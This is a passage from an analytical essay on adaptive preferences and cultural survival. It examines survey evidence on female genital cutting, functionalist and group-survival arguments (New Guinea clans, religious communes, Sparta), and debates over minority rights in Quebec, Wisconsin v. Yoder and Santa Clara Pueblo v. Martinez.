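Subtracting the figures for indifferent health leaves 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows who said they were ill. These rates are about the same, so nearly the whole gap between the groups comes from the vague category of indifferent health. This fits Sen's explanation, because vague complaints are easier to play down than a fever. But it is suspicious that no widows at all reported indifferent health. Interviewers may have used the category differently for women, or male relatives may have answered for them. Without medical examinations of the same people, the percentages also can't show how much illness the widows failed to report.

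Sen later pointed to a similar pattern between Indian states. People in Kerala live longer and have more schooling than people in Bihar, but they report more illness. But a 2009 analysis by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues found that poorer and less educated Indians generally reported worse health, as one would expect if people's answers follow their real condition. Deprived people therefore don't always underreport poor health. The Singur figures are a good reason not to compare the health of men and women by asking them how they feel, but they don't directly measure preferences, since a widow may think her health is fine and still want more food.

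### Turning the accounts into tests

An observer can't see inside a person's mind, but she can ask three questions about a preference. Each question sometimes leads her to accept a preference she should worry about, and sometimes to reject a harmless one.

A preference fails **the options test** if it would change when the person had more options. Some preferences pass only because they have hardened with age. A woman of 60 who never learned to read may turn down free lessons, but this doesn't mean that illiteracy served her well. Others fail only because a new option looks better than it is. Mothers who see advertisements for infant formula may stop breastfeeding, and where the water is dirty, their babies may become ill. It is therefore better to ask people again after they have lived with the new option for a while.

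A preference fails **the process test** if the person would reject the way she acquired it once she understood it. The fox who can't reach the grapes would presumably be embarrassed to learn why he thinks they are sour. But a girl whose parents trained her to obey may approve of that training too, so the test can miss its influence. The test can also count against a good preference. A pianist may hate the way her father forced her to practise and still have good reasons for loving music.

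**The power test** comes from Bernard Williams, who called it the critical theory principle. People's acceptance of those in power doesn't help justify that power if the power itself produced the acceptance. Suppose priests live on offerings and control all the schools, where they teach that the gods demand offerings. The pupils' belief in this teaching then can't justify the priests' position. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would give up such a belief if they understood how they came to hold it.

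The power test wrongly accepts harmful beliefs that don't depend on anybody's power. For example, the Fore had no ruler who gained from their belief that sorcerers caused kuru. The test can also wrongly reject true beliefs, because children learn about hygiene and arithmetic from adults who have power over them. Williams recognised that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief in the objectionable way. One sign is that the powerful, unlike a teacher who shows her pupils how to check a sum, punish people who question the belief or keep them from hearing the alternatives.

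### What women say about genital cutting

Female genital cutting means removing part of the external female genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. UNICEF's *Over four million girls still risk female genital mutilation* (2026) says that more than 230 million girls and women live with its consequences and that 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026, many of them under five.

The type of cutting varies a lot. In Mali, The DHS Program's *Enquête Démographique et de Santé (EDSM-VI) Mali 2018* found that 8% of cut women had had the wound sewn closed. Another 41% had had flesh removed, 25% had been nicked without losing any, and the rest didn't know or gave no answer.

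Girls usually have no say in whether they are cut, and many are too young to have an opinion. Surveys therefore mostly measure the approval of women who were cut long ago and may now have to decide about a daughter. UNICEF's *Female Genital Mutilation* (2020) reports that about seven in ten women in the affected countries think the practice should end, as do about half of those who have undergone it. In the countries where at least half of women are cut, opposition rose from 27% around 2000 to 54% about two decades later.

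The averages hide large differences between countries. UNICEF reports that in Mali in 2018, 76% of women and 74% of men wanted female genital mutilation to continue, while 17% of women wanted it to stop. UNICEF's *Statistical Profile on Female Genital Mutilation* for Sudan gives 41% support among women in 2014, although nearly nine in ten had undergone it. In The Gambia, support was 44% in 2018.

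Support also varies with schooling, but not equally everywhere:

| Women who want it to continue | No schooling | Primary | Secondary or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 55% | 47% | 23% |
| The Gambia | 47% | 50% | 39% |

UNICEF's *The Power of Education to End Female Genital Mutilation* (2022) compares only women who have undergone the practice, across the affected countries. Those with primary schooling are 30% more likely to oppose it than those with no schooling, and those with secondary schooling are 70% more likely.

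If schooling widens women's options and their knowledge of other ways of life, these figures suggest that much of the support would fail the options test. But UNICEF warns that educated women are also younger, richer and more likely to live in cities, so schooling may not be the cause. In The Gambia, support varies much more with ethnicity than with schooling. UNICEF reports 68% support in the ethnic group that favours the practice most and 10% in the group that favours it least.

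Ethnicity also complicates the comparison between cut and uncut women, which looks like the clearest evidence of sour grapes. A cut woman can't become uncut, so she has a motive to think she lost nothing. In Mali, 81% of cut women wanted the practice to continue, compared with 12% of uncut women. In The Gambia, only 6.6% of uncut women did, according to FGM/C Research Initiative's *The Gambia*. Some of this gap may come from women making peace with what happened to them, but many uncut women belong to groups that never cut their daughters, so they would probably oppose the practice anyway. A more useful comparison would be between sisters when only one was cut.

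In the same Malian survey, 74% of cut women thought that their religion required cutting, compared with 19% of uncut women. People can reconsider this belief if they meet others of the same faith who don't share it. The anthropologist Sara Johnsdotter found that many Somalis in Sweden turned against the practice after settling there, partly because they met Muslims from other countries who didn't do it. They also knew that Swedish law forbade it, so wider options don't fully explain the change, but their reasons still look more like learning than fear of the police.

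Learning about the risks of a practice doesn't always lead people to give it up. In Egypt, medical staff carried out female genital cutting for almost 80% of the girls who underwent it, compared with 17% of women aged 45 to 49. Many parents seem to have responded to warnings about the danger by going to a clinic, which suggests that they value the practice itself and weren't just unaware of the risks.

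### Whether families are trapped

An influential theory holds that many families practice genital cutting on their daughters only because other families do. If men insist on marrying cut women, a family that stops on its own ruins its daughter's chances of marriage, even if everybody would be better off without the practice. A mother in that position might tell an interviewer that she supports cutting when she doesn't endorse the custom and accepts it only so that her daughter can marry.

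Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set out a simple version of the theory and tested it. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. It brings a benefit b, and cutting costs c, which is smaller than b. If a share p of families cut, a family can expect pb − c from cutting and (1 − p)b from not cutting. The two are equal when

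p = (b + c) / 2b

With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 60% of families. Above that share, cutting earns a family more points than refusing and spreads until everyone does it, and below it, cutting disappears. A family gets 8 points where everyone cuts and 10 where nobody does, but a family that refuses where everyone else cuts gets nothing. A campaign that persuaded a little over 40% of families to stop at once would lead the rest to follow. Development agencies have spent millions on programmes that work this way, often with a festival at which families publicly promise to stop.

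If the theory is right, nearly every community should have a cutting rate close to zero or close to 100%. The researchers needed a better way to check this than asking parents, who may hide what they do. In Gezira, a state in Sudan, families who cut their daughters usually do so before the girls start school, and put henna on their feet then and at no other time in early childhood. Traces stay on the toenails for weeks. In 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

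Cutting rates were spread across the whole range, with no gap between low and high communities, and only one community reached 100%. The researchers also surveyed 2,458 adults to check whether a community might contain two separate marriage pools, one that cuts and one that doesn't. In every community, some said their family would refuse a marriage over cutting and others said it wouldn't. When the researchers added separate pools to the model, it still predicted rates near zero or 100%.

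They also gave 2,260 adults a computer test of whether they associate cut or uncut girls with positive words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster close to neutral.

Efferson and colleagues say that marriage prospects still matter to some families, but they reject the idea that whole communities are stuck. This seems right for Gezira, though the simple model treats all families as alike. If some families mind the drawbacks much more than others, there could be pressure to conform even where practices are mixed. The study also covers only one state, and a place such as Mali, where nearly everybody cuts, may be different.

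Cutting families in Gezira live next door to families that don't cut, so they know that another way is possible, and some of their neighbours would accept an uncut bride. This makes it harder to dismiss their support for cutting as the product of having no alternative. A mother may still have little choice if her husband or mother-in-law decides, but pressure from neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Vogt told the University of Zurich that some families have "important private reasons for cutting". A public promise to stop cutting may therefore only bring together people who had already decided to stop.

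A later experiment by the same group comes closer to a direct options test. The researchers made films in which members of a Sudanese family argue about whether to cut their daughters. Watching the films improved people's attitudes towards uncut girls, and one film had a fairly lasting effect. The arguments came from characters inside the culture, so the change looks more like reflection than obedience to outsiders. But the researchers measured attitudes and didn't show how many parents went on to leave a daughter uncut.

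### Shweder's objections

The anthropologist Richard Shweder thinks most condemnation of female genital cutting rests on poor evidence and a failure to listen. He argues that campaigners have exaggerated the medical harm, and relies on a 1999 review by Carla Obermeyer, who found that serious complications were less common than activists claimed. A study of more than 1,000 women in rural Gambia, published in 2001, partly supports him. Cut women were more likely to have certain infections, but no more likely to be infertile or to report pain during sex.

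The evidence on childbirth counts more strongly against Shweder's claim that the harm is "exaggerated". In 2006 a World Health Organization group published a study of 28,393 women who gave birth in hospitals in six African countries. Compared with babies of uncut women, babies were 32% more likely to die around the time of birth if their mothers had undergone extensive cutting, and 55% more likely if the wound had been sewn closed. For the mildest form, the increase was 15% and could have been due to chance. Women who give birth in hospital may not be typical, but that would not easily explain why the risk rose with the severity of cutting. Whether the harm is exaggerated therefore depends partly on the form of cutting.

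Shweder's other main argument is that outsiders misunderstand who wants the practice. Women usually organise it, many regard a cut body as cleaner, more beautiful and more fully female, and nearly all the societies that cut girls also circumcise boys. He cites the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, who grew up mainly in the United States and chose as an adult to undergo initiation in Sierra Leone, her family's home. She knew she had other options, so her endorsement clearly passes the options test and shows that support for cutting isn't always a symptom of deprivation. But one adult's endorsement can't stand in for that of a four-year-old girl.

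The power test gives a less certain result. Malian men and women support the practice about equally, which counts against the idea that men simply impose it on unwilling women. But people can pass on a rule that works against them. If women gain respect only by following the rule, and gain authority in old age by enforcing it on girls, older women have a reason to teach that it is right. Their power depends on that belief, whether or not men also benefit. An observer would have to find out what happens to women who speak against the practice. In some places, they lose friends, marriages or their standing in the community.

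Shweder also accuses Western critics of a double standard, because they tolerate male circumcision and cosmetic surgery on adult women's genitals. The comparison with cosmetic surgery is weak because the adults consent, but the comparison with circumcising baby boys is stronger, at least for the forms of cutting that remove little or no tissue from girls. A critic can accept this second comparison and conclude that parents should not have boys or girls cut.

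### Whether the idea silences people

Calling a woman's preference adaptive can be a polite way of ignoring her. If an observer believes her when she says a custom is bad for her, but blames her upbringing when she says it is good for her, then no answer she gives can count in the custom's favour.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. People often fit their aims to what is feasible, and a person who gives up hope of a career in music and comes to love teaching isn't deceiving herself. Bruckner would let people judge for themselves which of their adapted preferences are good. This standard would accept the teacher's preference, but it would also accept a girl's preference for obedience that her parents trained into her.

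Uma Narayan objects to Western writers portraying women in other cultures as either prisoners forced by men to follow a custom or dupes who accept it completely. She discusses women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who veil and live in seclusion. They complained to a researcher that the veil was hot and that seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also valued the respectability and status these practices gave them. Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase she takes from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti, and as aware of what they gave up and what they gained. She points out that Western women also follow rules about dress and appearance that they didn't invent and don't entirely like.

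A bargain of this kind shows that the women can think for themselves, but it doesn't show that the terms are good. If they could be respectable without the veil, many of them might stop wearing it. Asking whether they approve of veiling doesn't separate their view of the veil from their wish for respectability. It is better to ask about each separately, and to ask what they would do if they could stop veiling without losing anything.

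Khader accepts much of this criticism. She warns against blaming a person's mind for what her circumstances force on her, overlooking what she gains by giving something up, and mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Her definition is meant to avoid these errors. It excludes the music teacher's preference because she is flourishing. A preference that meets the definition can still be a reasonable response to bad conditions, and having one doesn't make a person incapable of running her life. Khader treats the label as a suspicion to test by talking to the person and improving her conditions, not as permission to overrule her.

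*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that even Khader's account covers too much. It considers a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. The mother may have no distorted values. She wants her daughter to live and sees no other way. The paper treats adaptive preferences as psychological traits, so it doesn't count forced trade-offs like this one. This seems the better usage because the remedies differ. The mother needs food or money, and discussing her values would be insulting.

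Khader's reply answers the charge of silencing well, but it has two weaknesses. First, her account needs at least a short list of goods to define basic flourishing, and such lists invite dispute. Second, if a woman keeps her preference after her conditions improve, an observer who is sure that lack of options shaped it can always say the conditions haven't improved enough. To guard against this, the observer should decide in advance what change would be enough, and then accept the woman's answer.

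Narayan's defence of women's choices also gives little support to cutting children. She thinks an adult's choice deserves respect even when her options are poor, provided nobody literally forces her. But when a girl under five is cut, her mother makes the choice for her. If families waited and let their daughters decide as adults, the number who agreed would be far better evidence of endorsement than any survey of women who were cut as children. It would still be imperfect evidence if women who refused couldn't find husbands.

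## Measuring by the survival of the group

By the standard of group survival, a culture serves its carriers if it keeps their community in existence. A custom may help do this even though many carriers would reject it if they had better options. Group survival differs from individual fitness, since a celibate order can last for centuries by recruiting new members.

### The functionalist source

The standard owes most to functionalism, a school of anthropology that explained customs by what they do for a society now instead of by how they began. Its two leading figures disagreed about whom customs serve. Bronisław Malinowski started from individuals' need for food, shelter and reproduction, according to the University of Alabama's account of the school, while A. R. Radcliffe-Brown started from social structure.

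Radcliffe-Brown (1935), in *On the Concept of Function in Social Science*, compared a society to a living body. A body keeps its structure as its molecules are replaced, and a tribe keeps its network of relations as some members die and others are born. The function of a funeral or a punishment is what it contributes to maintaining the social structure, just as the function of breathing is what it contributes to the life of the body. He offered this as a hypothesis to test, and accepted that some customs might have no function.

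Radcliffe-Brown refused to infer that a custom that keeps a society going is good for the people in it. In a footnote, he wrote that a tribe practising cannibalism and sorcery might hold together better than the United States of 1935, but that this would not make it the better society.

He also saw that survival is a poor test of a society's health. Doctors can define disease partly by the threat of death, but he argued that "societies do not die in the same sense that animals die." They usually change or join a larger society. "A pig does not become a hippopotamus", whereas a society can change its type without any break. He thought outright destruction was comparatively rare, and gave the example of Australian tribes overwhelmed by Europeans. If he was right, nearly every culture, including the worst, passes a test of bare survival.

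### Three things that can survive

Someone who praises a custom for keeping a group going may mean that its members stay alive, that their community holds together, or that their culture persists. One of these can happen without the others. The people of Cornwall had stopped speaking Cornish by about 1800, but they and their communities survived. Buddhism almost disappeared from India, where it began, but flourished in countries whose people had no connection with the first Buddhist communities. A clan can break up while all its members live on among relatives elsewhere.

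Arguments for a custom often shift between different meanings of "survival", as Williams complained that the Welsh nationalists did. Strictly, group survival means only the survival of the community. Whether a culture's survival is valuable in itself is a separate question.

### Clans in New Guinea

Groups smaller than a whole people disappear quite often. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) estimates the rate from ethnographers' records from New Guinea. The share of groups that disappeared per generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% across peoples, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands, 18% of clans disappeared every 25 years.

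Soltis and colleagues asked whether differences in clan survival could spread customs that benefit groups. If clans with a certain custom survive more often, and later split to replace those that failed, the custom becomes more common even if nobody understands its effect. They concluded that a single trait would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

A simple calculation gives times of that order. Suppose that a share *e*₀ of the groups without the custom disappears in each generation, and a smaller share *e*₁ of the groups with it. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows in each generation by a factor of

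(1 − *e*₁) / (1 − *e*₀)

For the custom to go from 10% of groups to 90%, this ratio has to rise 81-fold. With 25 years to a generation, that takes roughly:

| Groups lost per generation without the custom | If the custom prevents every loss | If it halves the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years | 13,600 years |
| 16.7% | 600 years | 1,150 years |
| 31.3% | 290 years | 540 years |

A custom only a century or two old has hardly been through selection by group survival. Customs can spread much faster if people copy successful neighbours or move in with them, but they then spread because they look attractive, not because they helped a group survive.

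In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002), Richerson, Boyd and Henrich explain that when a defeated clan disappeared, most of its members survived, fled and joined other groups. They call this "social extinction". The members must have grieved and lost their land, but they rarely lost everything they valued, because they mostly joined people who spoke their language and lived much as they did. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin points out that whole language groups vanished very slowly, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages.

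The Mae Enga way of life lasted even as individual clans formed and disappeared. Turchin cites one ethnographer's estimate that 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war. A standard that measures only whether the Mae Enga still exist does not count those deaths.

The New Guinea records contain little about which customs helped a clan survive. Richerson and colleagues find a clearer case in southern Sudan, where the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka land in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The two peoples had different rules about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. The Nuer rules helped maintain larger tribes, which could put more men into a fight. Many Dinka lineages survived and became part of Nuer tribes.

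This is decent evidence that the Nuer rules helped the Nuer win wars. It does not show that the rules made marriage better for Nuer husbands or wives, or that anything was wrong with the Dinka rules apart from the size of the army they could support. A Dinka family might have been well served by its customs until the Nuer arrived.

### How long communes lasted

American communes of the nineteenth century allow a closer look, because they were peaceful, there were many of them, and people joined by choice. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected data on the rules and rituals that 83 of them imposed. Every commune had to get its members to work for the common good even though each could gain by leaving the work to others. According to the theory they tested, demanding requirements help, because giving up alcohol, private property and contact with relatives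 shows that a member is serious, and people who only want free meals will stay away.

Religious communes made more than twice as many such demands as secular ones, and they generally lasted longer. In Sosis's earlier count of 200 communes, 39% of the religious ones were still going after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. The more demanding religious communes lasted longer than the less demanding ones, but extra demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

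The advantage of religion may not hold everywhere. Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after accounting for other factors. Survival depended instead on how many members a commune had, whether it owned its land and how long it had already lasted. This doesn't refute the nineteenth-century result, since modern communes operate in a very different country, but it is a reason not to treat that result as a general law.

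The rules that keep freeloaders out of strict communes also make it hard to leave, so these communes did not necessarily serve their members better. A member who has handed over her savings and broken with her family has little to go back to. In 1818 the Harmony Society, a community of German Protestants in Indiana, burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed, so anyone who left would have had trouble claiming a share. As with the Amish, these barriers may partly explain why people stayed.

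Strict rules probably did more than make it hard to leave. If that were all they did, they should have kept secular communes going too, and they didn't. Perhaps shared belief gave the sacrifices a meaning that made them worth bearing, in which case members of strict religious communes did get something from them. Or the demands religious communes made may have been harder to undo. To separate these explanations, one would want to know how many people left each year, what they were allowed to take with them, and whether they were glad they had gone.

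Material comfort is easier to check, at least for the Shakers. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) describes them as just as productive as nearby family farms. This counts against the idea that they lasted by keeping their members in misery, although output per farm doesn't measure how members felt about celibacy.

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a nineteenth-century commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years. Later scholars objected that this ignores why people joined. A commune that unemployed families set up to get through a depression might close after five years because everyone had found work, and it would count as a failure under Kanter's rule. The Oneida colony lasted more than 30 years, so it meets Kanter's standard, but Bertonneau counted it as maladapted by the test of survival. Kanter and Bertonneau both used longevity but disagreed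 because the idea of survival doesn't specify how long a group must last.

### Why survival might matter anyway

People must be alive to learn to read, enjoy a marriage or approve of anything, so a culture that gets its carriers killed also fails them by every other standard, except perhaps a martyr's. This is a powerful argument for keeping people alive, but it supports keeping the community together only where people depend on it, which many do. A family of Arctic hunters could hardly get through a winter alone, and members of a persecuted minority may have nobody else to protect them. If their community breaks up, they may lose their lives or their livelihoods.

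A group's long survival may also suggest that its customs contain knowledge nobody can put into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that groups flourished by following rules whose benefits they did not understand. Kayak builders similarly follow designs they could not have worked out alone.

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that water temples in Bali set the times when neighbouring rice farmers flooded their fields and left them fallow. In the 1970s officials urged farmers to ignore the temples and plant as often as they could. Water ran short, and pests multiplied because insects and rats could now move to a neighbour's crop when one field was bare. Under the temple schedule, the pests had starved because a whole area lay fallow at once.

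But the temples' age had only hinted at their worth, which the ruined harvests proved. An old custom deserves investigation before anyone abolishes it, especially if the damage would be hard to undo. Investigators still have to check how the custom affects crops, health or whatever else it is supposed to help.

### Why survivors mislead

A clan's age is weak evidence that its customs are useful. If every clan in New Guinea had equally useful customs and clans disappeared purely by chance, at the median rate, about 16% of them would still last ten generations, or roughly 250 years. Elders in each of these clans could explain which of its traditions had kept it going, but they would be wrong, because it had survived by chance.

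Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that didn't, makes this worse. If 100 villages adopt a harsh initiation for boys and 100 similar villages don't, ten of the first group and twenty of the second might remain after 250 years. Someone who visits only the ten will see an ancient custom in every one and may well credit it with their success, even though villages without it were twice as likely to survive.

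 The full count gives a village a 10% chance of lasting with the initiation and a 20% chance without it.

Sosis and Bressler largely avoid this error because their sample includes communes that failed. But communes that collapsed within a few months probably left the fewest records, so any such sample is likely to miss some of them.

Customs also survive together, whether or not each one helps the group. A village with a reliable spring and a cruel marriage rule may last because of the spring, and the rule will then look as old and well tested as the water supply.

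A group's long survival is evidence only about the conditions in which it survived. Norse farmers lived in Greenland for more than 400 years before their settlements disappeared in the fifteenth century. By 1300 they had succeeded there for three centuries, but the climate was getting colder, and European demand for their walrus ivory later fell. Historians still argue over which change mattered more. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, finds some evidence that designs for communal life became obsolete and that changing conditions made this worse, though the evidence is weaker than for its other results.

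### Sparta

A community can also last because it treats most of the people under its rule badly. Thucydides wrote that the Spartans had kept the same form of government for more than 400 years, and later admirers took this as proof of its excellence. Spartan citizens trained for war and left the farming to the helots, a people they held in bondage. Herodotus wrote that seven helots accompanied each Spartan at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Historians doubt the exact figure but agree that helots far outnumbered citizens. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that citizens could kill them without religious guilt.

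Sparta's customs of discipline and terror arguably helped it survive, since a small body of citizens needed them to control a much larger population. The system looks successful for a long time if only citizens count as carriers of the culture, but not if everyone who lived under it counts, because it was a disaster for the majority.

Spartan culture did not even preserve the citizens as a group. Herodotus gives their number as about 8,000 in 480 BC, and Aristotle wrote a century and a half later that there were fewer than 1,000. Citizens who could no longer pay their share of the common meals lost their status, so the rules that held the community together also reduced the number of citizens. After the Thebans defeated Sparta in 371 BC, they invaded its territory and freed the helots of Messenia, who got a state of their own. Sparta never recovered its power, and the Messenians were far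 better off.

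## Weighing a culture's survival against its members' interests

Spartan institutions lasted for centuries at the helots' expense. Liberal democracies face a far milder version of this conflict when a minority asks to restrict some of its own members so that its way of life doesn't disappear. The people will usually survive either way, but their culture may not, and political philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about how much its survival should count.

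### French in Quebec

*The Politics of Recognition*, by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, starts from the language laws of Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province. In the early 1990s, these laws kept French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools. They required businesses with more than 50 employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any language other than French.

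Taylor thinks the main purpose of such laws is to make sure that there will be people who want to use French. He writes that these policies "actively seek to create members of the community". A government would miss this purpose if it defended the laws as it defends clean air, by saying that French is a resource some people will want to use.

Many liberals object that a state shouldn't take sides between citizens who want to keep their ancestors' culture and those who would rather do something else. Taylor answers that a society can pursue a shared goal and still be liberal if it respects those who don't share the goal and never infringes fundamental rights such as free speech and due process. He considers the choice of language for a shop sign a lesser privilege, which a government may restrict for a strong reason.

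The Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, though it would have accepted a rule that every sign include French. Quebec then used the constitution's notwithstanding clause to keep the ban.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, replied that nobody can preserve a culture the way conservationists preserve a species. A culture continues because the people who grow up in it find it convincing. A state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would "rob the members of the very freedom to say yes or no". Habermas accepts subsidies and self-administration, and thinks Indigenous peoples have special claims because the majority took over their country. But the help is for the members, who must remain free to criticise their traditions or leave them.

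This reply works less well for languages, because a language can die even if everyone who speaks it wants to keep it. Suppose each of 1,000 families values the survival of its language at 10 points and a place at a majority-language school at 3. One family's choice hardly affects the language, so each family gains 3 points by switching. If they all switch, the language disappears and each family has 3 points instead of 10. A law that stopped every family from switching could give these families what they want. This argument would not justify the law to a family that valued the school at 12.

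K. Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who also replied to Taylor in *Multiculturalism*, was more worried about the next generation. He compares Quebec's policy to parents who press an arranged marriage on an unwilling daughter. He argues that if respect for her autonomy rules that out, it also rules out a whole generation imposing a form of life on its children. But he concedes that children don't start with values of their own, so adults have to give them some. This supports Taylor's case, since a school has to teach in some language, and an English-language school also creates members of a community. Appiah still thinks Quebec goes too far when it requires French-speaking parents to have their children taught in French.

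### Culture as a context of choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka tried to justify minority rights without claiming that cultures have value in themselves. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he argued that people can choose how to live only among options they understand, and that their culture supplies those options and gives them meaning. People whose culture is collapsing under outside pressure are therefore at a disadvantage they didn't choose, much like people born into poverty.

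Kymlicka later separated two kinds of claim. A group may ask for external protections, which limit what the larger society can do to it, such as guaranteed land or schools in its own language. Or it may ask for internal restrictions, which limit what its own members can do, such as a ban on changing religion. He accepts many external protections and rejects internal restrictions, because a culture that prevents its members from questioning their way of life no longer gives them a context of choice. (Some measures do both. If a people may not sell land to outsiders, none of its members can sell their own share or borrow against it.)

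He also distinguished a culture's existence from its character at a given time. In the 1960s, many French-speaking Quebeckers stopped going to church and the Catholic Church lost control of schools and hospitals, but their culture survived because they made these changes themselves. So protecting a culture doesn't require preserving its present customs.

Taylor objects that Kymlicka's argument covers only people who already depend on a threatened culture. It could justify helping today's French speakers for the rest of their lives, but not ensuring that there are French speakers in 200 years. He is right, but this is a problem for Kymlicka only if someone has a claim to French surviving that long. A child born in Quebec in 2200 will need some language and some culture, but English might serve that child as well as French.

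The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepted in a 1992 article that people need cultural materials in order to choose, but denied that these must come from a single culture. He described somebody of Irish ancestry who lives in San Francisco, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation. Such a life may be confusing, but it isn't short of options, so people can evidently do without a protected culture of their own.

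Kymlicka replied that this person isn't really living between cultures. He gets all these things in English, within an American society that has absorbed material from many places. An elderly Inuit hunter who speaks little English can't do the same, and moving to San Francisco wouldn't help him much. Each philosopher seems to be right about some people. Waldron shows that a person can live well after her ancestors' culture has changed beyond recognition, but that doesn't help somebody whose culture disappears when he is too old to learn another.

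### Women, exemptions and the freedom to leave

Okin's dispute with defenders of group rights is partly about what Kymlicka's test overlooks. A group can give women the vote and equal legal rights while parents teach their daughters at home that they must serve men, and an outsider who looks only for formal restrictions will miss this. Okin therefore concluded, to the shock of many readers, that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out and they joined a less sexist majority, though she would prefer the culture to reform itself.

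She also wanted young women to take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women may have come to defend the existing rules. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha wrote that this proposal "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". He added that many people from former colonies already hold liberal values, so the conflict isn't simply between foreign liberals and local elders. His objection is a fair warning about how outsiders choose whom to talk to, but it doesn't give a reason to leave young women out.

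Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, attacked legal exemptions for cultural groups in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He argued that a law should usually bind everyone if its purpose is good enough to justify forcing people to obey, and that the legislature should repeal it if not. Some countries let Sikhs ride motorcycles in turbans while requiring others to wear helmets. In Barry's view, either helmets prevent enough injuries to justify requiring everyone to wear them, or all riders should decide for themselves.

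One objection to Barry's argument is that a rule can be worth its burden for most people but not for a few. A helmet law is a nuisance to most riders, but it may force a devout Sikh to give up riding. Barry granted that this was possible but thought it seldom true. His argument works better as a reason to require groups to justify each exemption than as proof that no exemption is justified.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees that the conflict Okin sees between feminism and multiculturalism is real, but he would still tolerate communities that don't respect women's interests. He holds that groups get their authority from members who go along with it, so a community may live by illiberal rules as long as its members are free to leave. He thinks cultures have no right to survive, and if everybody leaves, the culture ends. He favors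 toleration partly because he distrusts the state, which can oppress people on a larger scale than a sect can.

Okin answered in a later article that girls often can't use the freedom to leave their culture. Their parents may give them less schooling than their brothers, marry them off early and teach them that a woman alone is nothing. Kukathas accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but says they can still be free to leave. That may be true of an adult with some savings, but a girl of 12 can't leave.

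### Amish schooling

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three fathers from Amish churches who had taken their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after eighth grade. Wisconsin law required attendance until 16, and a county court fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would expose their children to worldly values at the age when they were preparing for adult life in the church.

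The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It accepted testimony that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community, and concluded that one or two more years of schooling would add little, because Amish parents taught their children to farm and keep house. A non-religious community with equally old customs would have lost. The Court wrote that Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not have qualified for the same protection.

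The majority's reasoning is weak where it measures the value of schooling by what a child needs for "life in the separated agrarian community", because this assumes that the child will stay there. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, noted that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. The majority saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, but White found evidence in the same record that many children left. He thought the case was close and would have seen it very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

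Justice William Douglas partly dissented in Wisconsin v. Yoder because only one of the three children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said that she had left school because of her own religion. Douglas therefore accepted her father's exemption from the compulsory schooling law, but he wanted the other two children heard before their fathers were exempted.

Other arrangements were possible. In Pennsylvania, Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and worked at home the rest of the time. The fathers' lawyer proposed a similar plan, but Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it because it wouldn't be equivalent to ordinary schooling.

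### Membership in Santa Clara Pueblo

Santa Clara Pueblo is an Indian tribe in New Mexico that has existed for more than 600 years. In 1939 it adopted a rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults, but they couldn't vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They had no right to inherit her home or to stay on the reservation after her death.

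Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 federal law that requires tribes to give people equal protection. The trial court ruled for the Pueblo. It called membership rules basic to the tribe's survival and said that overturning them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed because the rule was recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran.

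In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from such suits and that, under the 1968 law, only people whom a tribe had detained could seek a remedy in federal court. Other complaints had to go to the tribe's own institutions.

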